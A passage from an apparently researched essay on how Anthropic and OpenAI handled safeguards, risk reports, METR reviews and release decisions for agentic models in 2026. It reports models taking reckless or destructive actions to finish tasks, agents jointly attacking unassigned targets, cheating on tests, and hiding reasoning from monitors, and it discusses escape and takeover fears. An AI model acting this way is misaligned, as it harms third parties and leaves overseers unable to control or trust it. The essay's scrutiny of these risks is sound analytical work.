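- attempts to distil the model
- work on building rival frontier models

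Anthropic concluded from its tests that getting past the hacking safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible.

The distillation classifier is the protection most easily traced to real use. Anthropic released it four months after exposing the Chinese laboratories' copying, so this lesson did change the safeguards. However, Anthropic had created the problem by selling access to the model.

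Anthropic added the fourth classifier because it was concerned that Claude could help other companies build equally dangerous systems without equal protections. The company kept adjusting the classifier after launch, and by 11 June had changed it to pass requests to an older model, as the others did.

Experience with agents also influenced the tests. The system card for Fable and Mythos has a chapter on agents, with separate sections on malicious use of Claude Code, malicious computer use, political influence campaigns and prompt injection. Anthropic had found customers attempting most of these. A company could probably think of such tests without observing real criminals, but knowing what criminals do makes the tests more realistic.

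Anthropic released Mythos 5 despite some reservations. It reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, and that its internal activity suggested it recognised them as transgressions. Anthropic also judged that the model fell below the threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It had revised that threshold two weeks before. Anthropic said the revision was meant to track the danger better, which may be true, but changing its own threshold so close to a launch invites suspicion.

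In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a chemical and biological classifier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Amodei has said that the company accepts wrongly blocking many requests from honest biologists to miss almost nothing dangerous. That tradeoff is much less attractive if part of the system isn't working.

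### OpenAI slows down

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that the model's hacking abilities were "critical", the highest grade on its scale. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if abilities advanced faster than safety work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a role reversal, because Anthropic was usually the more cautious company. The same month, Anthropic published a Risk Report saying that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there.

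OpenAI held Astra back only briefly. At the start of September, it confirmed that the model had reached the critical threshold and said a broad release would soon follow, with the strongest hacking abilities initially limited to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had taken a similar approach with Mythos and Fable.

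*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) quoted a person familiar with the laboratories as saying that the break-in at Hugging Face had started a wider change in how the laboratories thought about building stronger models safely. The break-in happened during a test, so the agent failure that seems to have changed the most minds didn't come from a release, even though millions of people had by then been using agents for over a year.

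### What METR made of Anthropic's risk ratings

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It argued in part that its experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment in the current ones unlikely. Early release is supposed to help in this way, but experience with earlier models is reassuring only if newer ones resemble them, and a more capable model may be better at hiding what it is doing.

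METR's October review agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities. But Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

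Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR wrote the review without the deeper access that Anthropic has since given some METR staff.

After two years of released agents, independent reviewers still thought that the models' limited abilities did more than safeguards to keep the risk of catastrophe low. They were judging weakness by a much higher standard, since the models of 2026 could break into real companies. This finding is a problem for the case for early release, because a safety argument that depends on what models can't do gets weaker as the models improve.

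METR had also questioned Anthropic's ratings for a different danger, that AI speeds up AI research until nobody can control it. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about this risk, and Anthropic prepared revisions. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

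METR also estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It estimated that AI itself probably caused most of the speedup. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

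The comparison with that threshold isn't exact. Anthropic clarified in April that the threshold in its policy is AI doubling the pace of progress seen from 2018 to 2024, which is a different baseline from METR's. Its August report lists a further update to the threshold. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has crossed a threshold when both the measurement and the threshold keep changing.

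### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked together to attack targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that a more capable group of agents with the same faults might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

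Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman backed the idea and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

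One argument in Amodei's essay fits badly with the case for early release. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have used the time well. The models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

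If this is right, developers learned the least from the weakest systems about the dangers that now worry Amodei most. The computer-use model of October 2024 was more capable than anything from 2023, but it still failed most of its tasks. Amodei's point therefore resembles Wentworth's objection, and it has the same exceptions, such as prompt injection. Developers also don't necessarily have to sell stronger models to learn from them.

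In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also limit how quickly companies could use each much stronger model to build the next, perhaps by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Amodei still opposed stopping AI development, and admitted that Anthropic's strategy had a built-in conflict. A leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

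By then some people in the field were much more alarmed. Paul Christiano, who in 2023 had been ambivalent about speeding up agents, now sat on OpenAI's board. Speaking personally, Christiano saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called the view that an overthrow could come that soon an outlier, even among people who work on extreme risks from AI.

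### Whether to keep the strongest models internal

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. It had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarised two technical worries. Models rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them, and the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or offer explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them.

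Some staff thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. A third possibility was to keep future models for internal use. Musk had suggested something similar in September, when he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a less strict version, which would give businesses and scientists limited access through specialised applications.

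Keeping a model internal protects people from some of the harms that followed the release of Claude Code. Criminals can't rent the model, and rivals can't distil it through fake accounts. It protects much less against a model that misbehaves on its own, because such a model can do damage while it works for its developer. Anthropic's August report rated catastrophic harm from customers' use of a misaligned model as less likely than harm from use inside the company. The 2026 break-ins also happened during Anthropic's own tests.

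Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data, and had no plans to sell it. Anthropic described the model as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains.

Withholding a model also makes it harder for outsiders to find its faults, because work like Rehberger's and the Stanford researchers' depends on publicly available agents. Outsiders might not know how capable AI has become, either. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone looking only at the public models could see steady progress with one sudden jump at Mythos, and that the acceleration became clear only when the internal models were included.

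Embedded evaluators could replace some of this scrutiny, but they depend on the company they evaluate. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its work. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic then removed the key evidence from their published report, saying the details would help competitors. That may well be true, since the report was about how to do AI research faster, but the removal left readers unable to check the most important conclusion.

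Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors have no clear standard to check a company against, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra wanted companies to publish more of the underlying evidence so that a wider group of people could work out what the standards should be.

These are good reasons not to treat an internal model as safe, but they aren't enough to justify releasing it. A company can have a few dozen experts inspect a dangerous model without giving it to millions of people. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed the first stage of training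 for one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

### Tighter safeguards and looser limits

On a generous reading, the developers did roughly what they had promised. They started with weak agents and added protections as the models became more dangerous, sometimes before they were sure the protections were needed. Anthropic gave up months of sales of its best model, and OpenAI delayed Astra. Both companies have also reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

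The other reading is that "early and limited" came to mean whatever the companies wanted to release next. Anthropic preferred to introduce computer use at ASL-2, later sold agents at ASL-3, and then replaced most of the fixed rules in its policy. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* pointed out that by June 2026, both companies were warning that AI was advancing too fast to control while releasing their strongest models yet and preparing to go public.

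The developers became stricter about weapons and hacking, mostly because of capability tests, but more permissive about what an agent may do with a customer's computer as the models grew stronger. Anthropic let Claude operate people's own Macs a month after it admitted that it was struggling to rule out a dangerous capability in Opus 4.6. It made auto mode the default in Claude Code on 14 August, the day it published a report raising its rating of the risk from misalignment. Auto mode was probably safer than asking tired users to approve everything, but it let a much stronger agent work with less supervision. Neither company has said at what level of model capability it would stop giving agents more freedom.
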